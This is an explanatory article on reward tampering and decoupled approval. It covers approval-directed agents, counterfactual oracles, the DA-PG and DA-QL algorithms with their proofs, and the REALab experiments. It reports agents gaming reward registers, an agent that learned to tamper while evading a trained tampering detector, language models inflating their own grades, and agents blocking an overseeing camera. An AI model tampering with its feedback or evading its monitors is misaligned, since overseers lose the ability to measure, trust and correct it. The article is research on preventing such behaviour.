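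A TI-considering agent can also be bribed, but the bribe must be larger. In the ten-step example, the current function values collecting rocks at 20 and the behaviour after a correction at −10, so the agent would accept the new function for any bribe worth more than 30. A threat would also work if resisting it were worse for the agent than accepting the change. The agent would require the same bribe from its own user as from an attacker, because it considers how the new function would change its behaviour, not who supplies it. The TI-ignoring agent is easy to correct, which also makes it easy to corrupt. Developers who choose it need to control who can access the reward function. Current-reward evaluation was meant to make such security measures less important, but here they are needed again to protect against outsiders.

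The choice between the two designs therefore depends on whether the initial function is more likely to be wrong from the start or to be damaged later. Let *p* be the probability that the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, and let *q* be the probability that a later accident or attack makes the agent collect rocks. Assume that the user corrects an initial mistake if the agent allows it, that nobody repairs later damage, and that the TI-considering agent avoids all such damage. Under the intended function, collecting the diamond scores 1 per step and collecting rocks scores −2. The TI-considering agent keeps its initial function, so it averages $(1-p) - 2p = 1 - 3p$. The TI-ignoring agent starts with a corrected function but may lose it, so it averages $1 - 3q$. The TI-considering agent is better only if *q* is greater than *p*.

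For most new systems *p* is high, because designers rarely get a reward function right on the first attempt. An available user can also repair later damage, which lowers the effective value of *q*. Protecting the function matters more when it has been thoroughly tested and nobody can intervene, as with a rover on another planet that might damage its computer by driving into a rock. Even then, a TI-considering agent that is supposed to refine its reward function by learning may gain by turning the learning off.

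Designers may be able to treat accidents and corrections differently within one agent. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if its training data recorded the movement the agent chose instead of the stumble that followed. Drunkenness would then count as a feature of the environment that often makes chosen movements fail, while the algorithm could still ignore the off switch. This works only when the interference depends on the action the agent chose in its current situation, and not when an overseer responds to the agent's whole policy, as the supervisor who tested it in simulation did.

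## Asking for approval of actions the agent did not take

Current-reward evaluation makes an agent pursue whatever reward function it has when it decides, which helps little if that function is already corrupt. For example, an assistant that learns its reward function from a user's ratings, and has overwritten some of them, will go on applying the function it corrupted. Decoupled approval works at an earlier stage, changing how developers gather feedback so that an action that corrupts the feedback gets no credit for the corruption.

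Current-reward evaluation also doesn't match how most deep reinforcement learning works in practice. A current-reward agent has to score an action's outcome before taking the action. Most deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network, works by trial and error, so the agent acts, receives a score and then adjusts. In the Alignment Newsletter, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of an assistant that learns from a file of its user's ratings. Under current-reward evaluation, the assistant would check with the user before overwriting the file, and she would refuse. A trial-and-error learner would overwrite the file first and then learn from the top ratings it had put there. The user cannot approve every action in advance, because there are too many and the agent has to act to learn.

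Decoupled approval avoids this by asking her about a different action from the one the agent takes. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues announced the method, they described it as closely related to two older ideas, approval direction and counterfactual oracles.

### Acting on predicted approval

Paul Christiano proposed approval direction in a 2014 essay, *Approval directed agents*. His agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action if she thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The overseer seldom has to rate anything, because the agent relies on predictions of her ratings. Most designs instead give an agent a goal and leave it to find actions that achieve it.

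Training an agent on approval gives up some performance, because the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and its overseer. A chess program trained this way would pass over a winning move that its overseer would call a blunder. In return, mistakes in the setup tend to do less damage. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent does mediocre work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work hard against her.

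The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If she gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. Christiano suggests a very bad rating for wrongly crossing. For example, a rating of −1,000 would lower the expected rating of driving across to about −9.

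In one version of the 2014 design, the agent learns from examples. The overseer can rate any action at any time, including one the agent did not take. Christiano expected this agent not to try to manipulate the ratings, but that depends on which ratings it learns from. If it learns only from ratings of actions it has just taken, it learns how the overseer rates an action after that action has had a chance to influence the overseer.

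Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* (2016) describes a procedure that avoids this. One learner proposes each action, and 99% of the time the system carries it out. In the remaining cases, a second learner may challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from other AI systems built the same way. The system then discards the proposal and asks for a new one. The first learner therefore receives scores only for actions that the system did not carry out, so a proposal to seize control of the scoring cannot raise its own score by succeeding.

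A proposal can still influence the operator through its description. Christiano worried about actions that would compromise her judgement or software as soon as she looked at them. His main safeguard was help from other AI systems, but he was unsure how well this would work once the systems were much more intelligent than their users.

The choice of which cases to review also matters. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, any case may become training data, and the system selects cases only after the learner has committed to an action. As long as the learner cannot predict which cases will be selected, it cannot behave well only on those.

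### Judging a state from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues formalized decoupling in 2017 as a way around their own impossibility theorem. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If standing in the shower breaks a robot's reward sensor, the robot's only information about the shower's reward comes from the broken sensor, and nothing contradicts the false reading.

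With decoupled feedback, an agent in state $s$ receives a pair $\langle s', \hat{R}_s(s') \rangle$, consisting of a randomly chosen state $s'$ and the reward of $s'$ as reported from $s$. Several existing ways of teaching an agent have this form. For example, a story describes events happening elsewhere, and an expert's choice between two routes reveals something about where the routes lead.

The paper's smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary learner observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. These may be the true rewards, but the true rewards could also both be 0, if the second state is corrupt, or both be 1, if the first is. The learner can rule out only a true reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, because then both states would have to be corrupt. In each state, a decoupled learner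 receives a report on the rewards of both. If both reports give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, the learner knows that these are the true rewards, because any other combination would require both states to be corrupt.

The general theorem works by majority vote. Let $q$ be the largest number of states that can be corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward function in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. For example, if $q = 3$ and the agent observes a reward from seven states, at most three observations are false, so at least four are true and agree. Once the agent can learn the rewards, its average regret per step falls to zero in the long run.

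The limit on corrupt states is essential because without it every viewpoint could give the same false information. Everitt and colleagues consider the limit plausible for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is rather than what it is asking about, but less plausible for a person who makes systematic errors.

Uesato and colleagues had the agent ask about a different action in its current state instead of about a random state, which concentrates the evaluator's effort on situations the agent meets. They also replaced the limit on the number of corrupt states with the assumption of query-independent additive corruption. Under this assumption, every state may be corrupt, provided that the corruption adds the same amount to all answers given there.

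### Answers that nobody reads

The other precursor comes from work on oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle can still affect the world because people act on its answers. For example, a forecast that a company will do well may attract investors and so come true. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore benefits from making self-fulfilling forecasts. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a counterfactual oracle, which receives reward only when nobody reads its answer.

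After the oracle answers, a random event $E$, called an erasure, happens with some small probability. If it happens, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. If $F$ is the quantity in question and $o$ is the answer, the reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

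where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest expected score to an honest estimate of the expected value, such as $-(F-o)^2$. The answer can affect the reward only when $I_E$ is 1. In that case nobody has seen the answer, so it cannot have changed $F$. The oracle does best by answering $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the value to expect if nobody reads its forecast.

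Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. An oracle scored on its published forecasts could forecast 10.5 for this company and be right, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The counterfactual oracle had no incentive to make such a forecast, because it was trained to predict what each company would earn if no forecast were published. Its error therefore fell to zero in erased episodes but not on published forecasts.

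The design requires an automatic scoring system that resists manipulation. It also requires that nobody ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* draws the oracle with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning. According to *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, the original design is supervised learning on a random sample of cases, and Christiano's counterfactual oversight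 applies the same idea to imitating people.

In the oracle design, people never see the answers that become training data. An assistant that works alongside its user cannot alternate between acting and learning so easily, because it is always affecting her world, even while she fills in the feedback form. Decoupled approval lets the assistant act and learn in the same step by taking one action and asking for approval of a separate one.

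### One action to take, another to ask about

Uesato and colleagues introduce their method by first describing an impractical one, human-in-the-loop approval. At each step, the agent describes its proposed action to the evaluator and acts only after she has scored it. If the agent proposes to overwrite the ratings file, it receives her score before the file changes.

The evaluator only has to see that rewriting a file does nothing to make the assistant more useful, as Shah notes in the Alignment Newsletter. She does not need to recognise the proposal as tampering, so she meets a weaker requirement than a tampering detector must. Uesato and colleagues call an evaluator tampering-agnostic if her scores contain no information about what corrupts the feedback, and their proofs allow for such an evaluator.

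Decoupled approval keeps the evaluator's uncorrupted judgement of a proposed action but lets the agent act without waiting for it. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, the taken action $a$, and asks the evaluator about the other, the query action $k$. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely, depending on her score. The two draws match only by chance, so the agent is equally likely to ask about overwriting the file whether or not it has overwritten it.

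Human-in-the-loop approval lets the agent hold back an action that scored badly, but under decoupled approval the agent takes actions nobody has vetted, so it may tamper by accident while it is still exploring. Training does not reinforce this tampering. That is enough if each act does little harm, but not, Shah points out, if a single act, such as rewriting the reward function's source code, does irreversible damage. He adds that an agent that reasons about its actions beforehand, instead of learning only from experience, might never try tampering if it has nothing to gain.

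The method also needs approval rather than ordinary rewards. A standard learner credits an action with the rewards that follow it. If an assistant books a dentist's appointment in March and the user is happier in April, April's reward counts in favour of the booking. But if the assistant only asks about the booking and does something else, April's reward results from what it did. Crediting that reward to the booking would reinforce one action for the results of another. The immediate reward doesn't help either, so the evaluator's approval has to reflect the action's long-run value, which is a demanding judgment to make.

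### The policy-gradient algorithm

Uesato and colleagues give two algorithms. The simpler one, decoupled approval policy gradients (DA-PG), adapts policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. The policy $\pi_\theta$ depends on a list of numbers $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. The score function, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, is the direction in which to change $\theta$ so that the agent chooses $k$ more often in state $s$. Each training step runs as follows.

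1. The agent observes the current state $s$.
2. It draws a taken action $a$ and a query action $k$ independently from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$.
3. It carries out $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$.
4. It receives the observed approval for the query, $\tilde{d} = c(s', k, \delta(s, k))$.
5. It changes $\theta$ by $\alpha \, \tilde{d} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning.

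In step 4, the evaluator judges $k$ in the state where the agent asked, but the corruption comes from $s'$, which $a$ helped bring about. The standard algorithm with coupled approval differs only in step 2, where it draws a single action and uses it as both $a$ and $k$.

The paper's central result about DA-PG says that, under query-independent additive corruption, the expected update in every state is exactly what it would be if there were no corruption. The proof is short. Since $\tilde{d} = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$, the expected update, leaving out the constant $\alpha$, splits into two parts:

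$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The first part is the update that an agent with uncorrupted approval would make. In the second part, $c_{s'}$ depends on the taken action and on chance events in the world, while the score function depends on the query. The agent drew the two actions independently, so the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

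$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The expected score function is always zero, because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient divided by the original quantity:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The second part is therefore zero, however large the corruption is. The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. If the corruption adds the same bonus whichever action is queried, its effects on the policy cancel on average.

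The argument also covers corruption left over from earlier steps. If the agent damaged the feedback form last week, the damage is part of the present state and adds the same amount to the feedback whichever action the agent asks about.

With coupled approval, the proof fails at the step that splits the expectation into a product, because the corruption and the score function now both depend on $a$. The second part becomes $\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]$, the direction in which expected corruption rises fastest, so training pushes the agent towards more corruption as well as more approval. Uesato and colleagues derive when the agent will prefer to tamper. Suppose that a tampering action earns 3 points less true approval than the best action, but is 10 percentage points more likely to lead to a state that inflates the feedback. The agent will prefer to tamper once the inflation exceeds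 3 divided by 0.1, or 30 points.

### A two-action example

The paper's simplest test has two actions, a good one with a true approval of 1 and a bad one with a true approval of 0. But taking the bad action adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next.

| | Agent asks about the good action | Agent asks about the bad action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the good action | 1 | 0 |
| Agent takes the bad action | 11 | 10 |

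With coupled approval, the agent always asks about the action it took, so it receives only the 1 at the top left and the 10 at the bottom right. The bad action appears better by 9 points. With decoupled approval, all four cases occur. If the agent takes the bad action with probability $p$, the average feedback is $1 + 10p$ for queries about the good action and $10p$ for queries about the bad one. The good action is ahead by 1 however often the agent tampers.

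Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ controls the policy, and the agent takes the bad action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which rises with $\theta$. Given these gaps, the expected policy-gradient update to $\theta$ is proportional to $9p(1-p)$ under coupled approval and to $-p(1-p)$ under decoupled approval. At $p = 0.5$, the coupled agent moves towards tampering at a rate of 2.25, while the decoupled agent moves away from it at a rate of 0.25.

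The second agent learns more slowly because its signal is weaker and also noisy. The corruption cancels only on average, and each answer still contains either 10 extra points or none. At $p = 0.5$, the extra points have a standard deviation of 5, five times the gap the agent has to detect. Even after 200 independent answers about each action, the estimated gap would have a standard error of about 0.5. Subtracting a baseline, which is a running estimate of the usual feedback in that state, removes a constant offset but not these fluctuations. The noise shrinks as the agent learns, because an agent that has almost stopped taking the bad action almost never receives the extra points.

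Uesato and colleagues trained each algorithm 100 times on this problem from random starting points. DA-PG favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 95 runs, while the coupled version did so in none. In the other five DA-PG runs, the starting point favoured the bad action so heavily that the agent explored too little to learn. DA-PG also outperformed the coupled version in larger randomly generated problems and in a 3D simulation, where corruption may not fit the assumption as closely.

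### Incentives without a stated objective

The design of a current-reward agent specifies what the agent maximises, so one can ask what an optimal agent would gain by tampering. A learning algorithm, however, is only a rule for changing a policy, and it is not always obvious what, if anything, it maximises. Uesato and colleagues therefore define incentives by how the rule changes the policy.

An algorithm has a **convergence incentive** for a policy if the policies it produces during training converge to that policy with probability 1. The incentive is aligned if that policy is approval-optimal, meaning that it earns the highest true approval in every state.

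An **update incentive** concerns each step along the way. Write $\bar{R}(\theta)$ for the expected true approval of the policy $\pi_\theta$ in a given state, and $\bar{\theta}_{t+1}$ for the average value of the parameters after the next update. The update incentives are aligned if

$$\bar{R}(\bar{\theta}_{t+1}) \geq \bar{R}(\theta_t)$$

in every state and at every step. The average update never makes the policy worse by the evaluator's real standards, although an individual update may.

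An algorithm can have one kind of aligned incentive without the other. Training could improve the policy at every step but never reach the best one, or it could reach a good policy only after a period of tampering. The second possibility matters if tampering during training does lasting harm.

For DA-PG, the paper proves aligned update incentives in a simple case, where the policy is a mixture of two fixed policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. A number $z$ sets the share of $\pi_1$, which is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. By the result about expected updates, the average change in $z$ is

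$$\alpha \, \sigma'(z)\,\big[\bar{R}(\pi_1) - \bar{R}(\pi_2)\big].$$

Since $\sigma'(z)$ is always positive, the mixture shifts towards the policy with higher true approval, and the corruption does not appear in the formula.

DA-PG has no such simple guarantee when the policy is a neural network. Its updates still point in the right direction on average, but like ordinary policy-gradient training, it can settle on a mediocre policy even with perfect feedback. It converges to the best policy when expected approval is a concave function of the parameters, because such a function has no lesser peaks where training can get stuck.

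### The Q-learning algorithm

The second algorithm, decoupled approval Q-learning or DA-QL, has a full convergence proof, although only for problems small enough to keep a separate estimate for every state and action. Here the discount factor is 0, because approval already covers later consequences, so the estimate $Q(s,k)$ simply moves towards the observed approval:

$$Q(s,k) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,k) + \alpha\,\tilde{d}.$$

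The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and usually asks about that action too. Otherwise it chooses at random, with separate draws for the action it takes and the action it asks about. As the agent gains experience of a state, the rate of random actions falls towards zero. The rate of random queries falls only to a fixed minimum, so the agent keeps asking about actions it has almost stopped taking.

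The learning rate also depends on the query:

$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_{\text{init}}}{M(s)\,\pi_K(k \mid s)}.$$

Here $M(s)$ counts the visits to state $s$, $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ is a constant, and $\pi_K(k \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent asks about action $k$ in state $s$. Dividing by this probability is the importance-sampling correction. An action that the agent asks about one time in twenty receives an adjustment twenty times as large as it would without the division. The larger adjustments offset the less frequent queries, so every action in a given state has the same expected learning rate, $\beta = \alpha_{\text{init}}/M(s)$.

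The expected change in the estimate for $k$ is therefore

$$\beta\,\big(\delta(s,k) + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}] - Q(s,k)\big).$$

The expected corruption is the same for every query, so it drops out when one compares two of them. The difference between the expected changes for $k_1$ and $k_2$ is

$$\beta\,\big[\big(\delta(s,k_1) - \delta(s,k_2)\big) - \big(Q(s,k_1) - Q(s,k_2)\big)\big].$$

If the evaluator prefers $k_1$ but the agent does not yet rank it higher, this expression is positive, and $k_1$'s Q-value rises on average relative to the alternative's. This is the Q-learning counterpart of an aligned update incentive.

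Uesato and colleagues then prove that the gap between any two estimates in a state converges, with probability 1, to the gap between the evaluator's true scores. They adapt the standard convergence proof for Q-learning. At each visit, the error in the gap shrinks by a fraction $\beta$ and picks up noise with a mean of zero. The learning rates fall slowly enough for the error to keep shrinking and quickly enough for the noise to average out. Convergence requires the agent to keep returning to the state, because the estimates improve only when they receive feedback.

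The theorem concerns the gaps between estimates. The estimates may all be too high by the same amount, but their order is right, so an agent that picks the highest one will end up with an approval-optimal policy.

### When the policy is a hidden common cause

Without the importance-sampling correction, DA-QL can learn to tamper. The draws of $a$ and $k$ are independent at each step, but both come from the current policy, which changes during training. When the policy gives the bad action a high probability, the agent often takes that action and often asks about it. Over the whole of training, questions about the bad action therefore tend to coincide with corruption, even though asking them does not cause any. This is confounding, with the policy as the common cause.

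Hypothetical numbers for the two-action example show how strong the effect can be. Suppose training alternates between two equally long phases. In one, the agent takes the bad action 95% of the time and asks for approval of it 95% of the time. In the other, it does each 5% of the time.

| Query | Average feedback while the agent favours the bad action | Average feedback while it favours the good action | Average over all queries | Average with equal weight on each phase |
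|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 10.5 | 1.5 | 1.95 | 6 |
| Bad action | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9.05 | 5 |

The good action is ahead of the bad one by 1 point within each phase. But 95% of the questions about the bad action come in the phase when corruption inflates all answers, and only 5% of the questions about the good action do, so the bad action is ahead by about 7 points when all the answers are pooled. The correction gives rare questions more weight so that both phases count equally for both actions, which recovers the true gap of 1 point.

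In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, the uncorrected algorithm fell into a cycle. While the agent favoured the bad action, it occasionally asked about the good action and received inflated answers, so its estimate for the good action slowly rose until it exceeded the estimate for the bad one. The agent then switched to taking the good action and asking about it, the inflation stopped, and the estimate fell sharply. The estimate for the bad action had hardly changed, because the agent was no longer asking about it, so it was again the higher of the two. It remained higher for almost all of training.

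Each version ran 100 times from randomly drawn initial estimates. The agent favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs with the correction, 15% of runs without it, and none of the runs with coupled approval. Even in the worst runs with the correction, the agent favoured the good action more than half the time.

Decoupling has some value even without the correction. When the initial estimates were 0 for the good action and −1 for the bad action, the uncorrected algorithm could learn the good action, whereas coupled approval led immediately to tampering. An agent that rarely tampers at the start has few corrupt periods in which the correlation could build up. Developers who already guard against tampering in early training may therefore benefit from decoupling even if their correction is imperfect.

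DA-PG needs no separate correction for rare queries. The score function in its update is $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ divided by $\pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, so rarer queries already get larger adjustments.

This failure would be easy to miss in a causal influence diagram, because no arrow leads from the query to the corruption. The evaluator gives the same feedback and the agent chooses actions in the same way with or without the correction, but only one version learns to tamper. Uesato and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot always tell what an algorithm optimises from the feedback it receives, and have to study its updates. Many deep learning systems change the weights of their training examples for other reasons, for instance by replaying surprising experiences more often. Developers who add such a feature to DA-QL would have to check that queries about tampering do not coincide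 with tampering again.

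## Experiments where feedback can be physically corrupted

In the two-action problem, a line of code added the 10 extra points, so the corruption was additive and query-independent by construction. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues also tested decoupled approval on neural-network agents in REALab, a simulated 3D environment that DeepMind researchers built to study tampering. Corruption in REALab happens through physical contact.

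### Scores made of blocks

Unlike most simulators, REALab sends feedback through objects that the agent can move. Kumar and colleagues call these objects registers. Each register in these experiments consisted of a base block and an offset block, and the distance between them represented a number. The feedback function set the distance to match the score, and the learning algorithm then read the score from the blocks. If the agent pushed or threw a block before the algorithm read the score, the algorithm read a different number. Moving the offset block changed only the next reading, while moving the base block changed every later reading in the episode.

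In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent saw the world in first person and had a fixed time to collect apples. Small apples in a large room were worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lay behind a door, which the agent could unlock by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best strategy was to collect the small ones first.

The experimenters could see both the true feedback, which the feedback function produced, and the observed feedback, which the agent received. Without interference, the two differed only by small errors in the simulated physics. An episode counted as tampering if they differed by more than 10 at any point. Accidents, such as bumping into a block on the way to an apple, could therefore count as tampering too. To find out how common accidents were, Uesato and colleagues trained a comparison agent whose rewards bypassed the registers.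 It gained nothing by moving the blocks, but it still disturbed them enough to count as tampering in 6% of episodes.

### A simulated evaluator

No people took part. The approval scores came from the comparison agent's Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much total reward will follow each action. The approval for a query action $k$ was its estimate minus the average estimate for all the available actions:

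$$\delta(s,k) = Q(s,k) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{k'} Q(s,k').$$

For example, if the network predicted totals of 14, 13 and 9 for three actions, the average would be 12 and the approval scores would be +2, +1 and −3. The network had learned from secure rewards, where moving a block lowered the total only by wasting time. It was therefore tampering-agnostic, as the proofs allow.

This evaluator had already learned the long-run value of each action by training on the task with rewards that no agent could corrupt. Developers with such rewards could train their agent on them directly. The experiment therefore assumes good judgement and tests only whether the agent can learn from it through a channel that the agent can corrupt.

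The experiment also used far more feedback than people could give. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps, although many stopped improving much earlier. A person giving one score per second without a break would need more than three years to score that many steps. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier systems that learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those systems did not use decoupling, and decoupling makes the learning signal noisier.

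### What myopia removes and what decoupling adds

The table gives the results for Unlock Door. Return means the true reward that the agent collected per episode, whatever the registers showed.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
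| DA-QL without the importance-sampling correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| DA-QL | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agent learned to move the blocks and mostly neglected the apples. Its observed returns were on a scale roughly 300 times larger than the secure-reward agent's. Its long horizon makes this strategy attractive. Suppose that shifting the base block adds 10 to every later reading and 400 steps remain. Ignoring discounting, the shift is worth 4,000 points to an agent that adds up future rewards, while a good episode of apple collecting is worth about 15. A myopic agent would count only the first 10 of those points.

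A myopic agent also has no reason to walk towards a register to tamper with it later. The agents with coupled approval collected apples as intended until their route took them near a register. They then threw or carried a block to get a high score and went back to the apples. Decoupling removes this remaining incentive, because the high score no longer counts in favour of the action that produced it.

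The standard agent used a form of Q-learning, so the other Q-learning agents are the fairest comparison. Switching from standard rewards to coupled approval reduced tampering from 78% to 26% of episodes, and decoupling reduced it to 12%. Myopia may not explain all of the first reduction, because the agent also received scores from an expert evaluator instead of ordinary rewards. The policy-gradient agents differed only in decoupling, which reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for the agent with secure rewards.

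Each result is an average over two training runs. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for standard RL, where they varied by 20 points across three runs. The reductions from decoupling are much larger than 3 points, although two runs give only a rough idea of the variation. Returns varied by less than 1 point between runs, so the policy-gradient agents' returns of 13.4 and 13.7 are effectively the same. Occasionally throwing a block took little time away from collecting apples.

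DA-QL still tampered twice as often as the agent with secure rewards. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah suggested that this could be noise. Uesato and colleagues suggested that the importance-sampling correction may work less well when a neural network estimates the values. Noise is the less likely explanation because results varied little between runs, but the experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

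How much decoupling adds to myopia depends on where the agent can tamper. In Unlock Door, collecting apples often brought the agent close to a register. If the registers had been far from its normal route, myopia alone might have been enough. Uesato and colleagues expect real systems to take larger actions than the small movements in REALab, partly because people find larger actions easier to judge. A single action, such as an instruction to a lower-level controller, could then set off a long series of movements that ends in tampering. Myopia would not prevent this, because the whole series would count as one action.

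REALab also reset the blocks after every episode, so these experiments did not test the irreversible damage that Shah warns about.

### Training against a detector

Uesato and colleagues compared decoupled approval with a more obvious remedy, detecting and penalising tampering. They trained a neural network to recognise tampering from labelled examples of standard agents and agents with secure rewards. The network detected every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent that was not in the training data.

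They then trained a new standard agent with the detector in place. The agent lost reward in proportion to the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that probability rose above 50%. The detector delayed the agent in learning to tamper, but the agent eventually found a less conspicuous way of moving the blocks. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it did so without triggering the detector. The detector had been accurate on the kind of tampering it was trained on, but training the agent against it rewarded any method the detector missed.

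The same detector worked well on an agent with secure rewards. Tampering fell from 6% to 2%, the return hardly changed, and no episode ended early. That agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so the penalty only made it more careful around them. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend using detectors together with algorithms that don't reward undetected tampering. Developers could also use a detector to decide whether to release a system, but finding no tampering is weak evidence of safety if the agent has learned to evade that detector in training.

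### An easier task and a thousand random worlds

In a second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. Standard RL tampered in 68% of episodes and earned a return of 1.6. With policy gradients, coupled and decoupled approval each led to tampering in 1% of episodes, with returns of 14.4 and 13.7. With Q-learning, the tampering rate was 1% for coupled approval and 3% for decoupled. Decoupling therefore did not reduce tampering on this task.

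For Seek-Avoid, however, Uesato and colleagues trained the evaluator with a penalty for tampering, calculated by comparing true and observed feedback. Tampering-agnostic evaluators had often tampered on this task themselves, as had the agents that learned from them. Such an evaluator may approve of a route that moves the blocks, and decoupling doesn't change that preference. Decoupling removes the extra incentive that comes from corrupted scores, so accidental tampering stays rare only if the behaviour the evaluator prefers mostly leaves the feedback intact.

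The third test used 1,000 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. Each state corrupted the feedback by a random amount, on a larger scale than the true rewards. The evaluator was a Q-learning agent trained without corruption, and an agent succeeded if it earned more than 80% of the evaluator's true return. DA-PG succeeded in all 1,000 problems and the coupled version in 35%. On average, the coupled agents received more observed approval than the DA-PG agents but less true approval.

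These problems exactly satisfy the assumption that corruption is additive and independent of the query, so they show that DA-PG can learn well in practice where the proof applies. REALab is a harder test because a displaced block is not guaranteed to add the same amount to every answer.

Uesato and colleagues also tried sending demonstrations through the registers, encoding an expert's action as a number for the agent to imitate. Two imitation learners that did well with secure demonstrations earned only about a half and a quarter as much when the demonstrations came through the registers. Random movements often shifted a register by a constant amount for a whole episode. Approval can tolerate such an offset, because the best action still scores highest after 2 is added to every score. The same offset can ruin a demonstration, since adding 2 to the number of the expert's action turns action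 3 into action 5.

### Experiments since 2020

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the REALab experiments. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues described REALab as an internal platform when they shared drafts of their two papers, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the work. The later experiments described here test related ideas, but they do not sample the query action and the taken action separately.

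Some experiments confirm that standard training still leads to tampering. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned reward for relieving simulated needs, up to 0.75 points per episode, and one action reset those needs directly. With this action available, agents learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Yet they could have earned more reward by solving the task than by tampering instead, since some route to the goal earned more than 0.75 points on all 200 layouts Metoyer checked. The learning algorithm failed to find this better policy. In one version of the task, deducting 0.1 points for each use of the reset action solved the problem in every run. Metoyer could do this because he knew which action was tampering, whereas the REALab detector had to recognise tampering.

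Language models can behave similarly. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to do a task and then grade their own work. When one model's grades for its summaries served as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from an outside measure, quality reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting call the second setup decoupled, but it resembles REALab's secure rewards more than decoupled approval, because the model could influence the score only through its summaries.

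*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested myopic approval more directly, without decoupling. In one of its gridworlds, Camera Dropbox, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can get reward for both boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the released data and found that ordinary RL ended up exploiting this in 91.5% of cases and myopic approval in none. Blocking the camera increases reward only in later steps, so myopia should be enough to prevent it.

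Heath also replaced the ideal evaluator with a learned one. With the best version, the agent did no reward hacking but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal evaluator. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may simply have needed more training.

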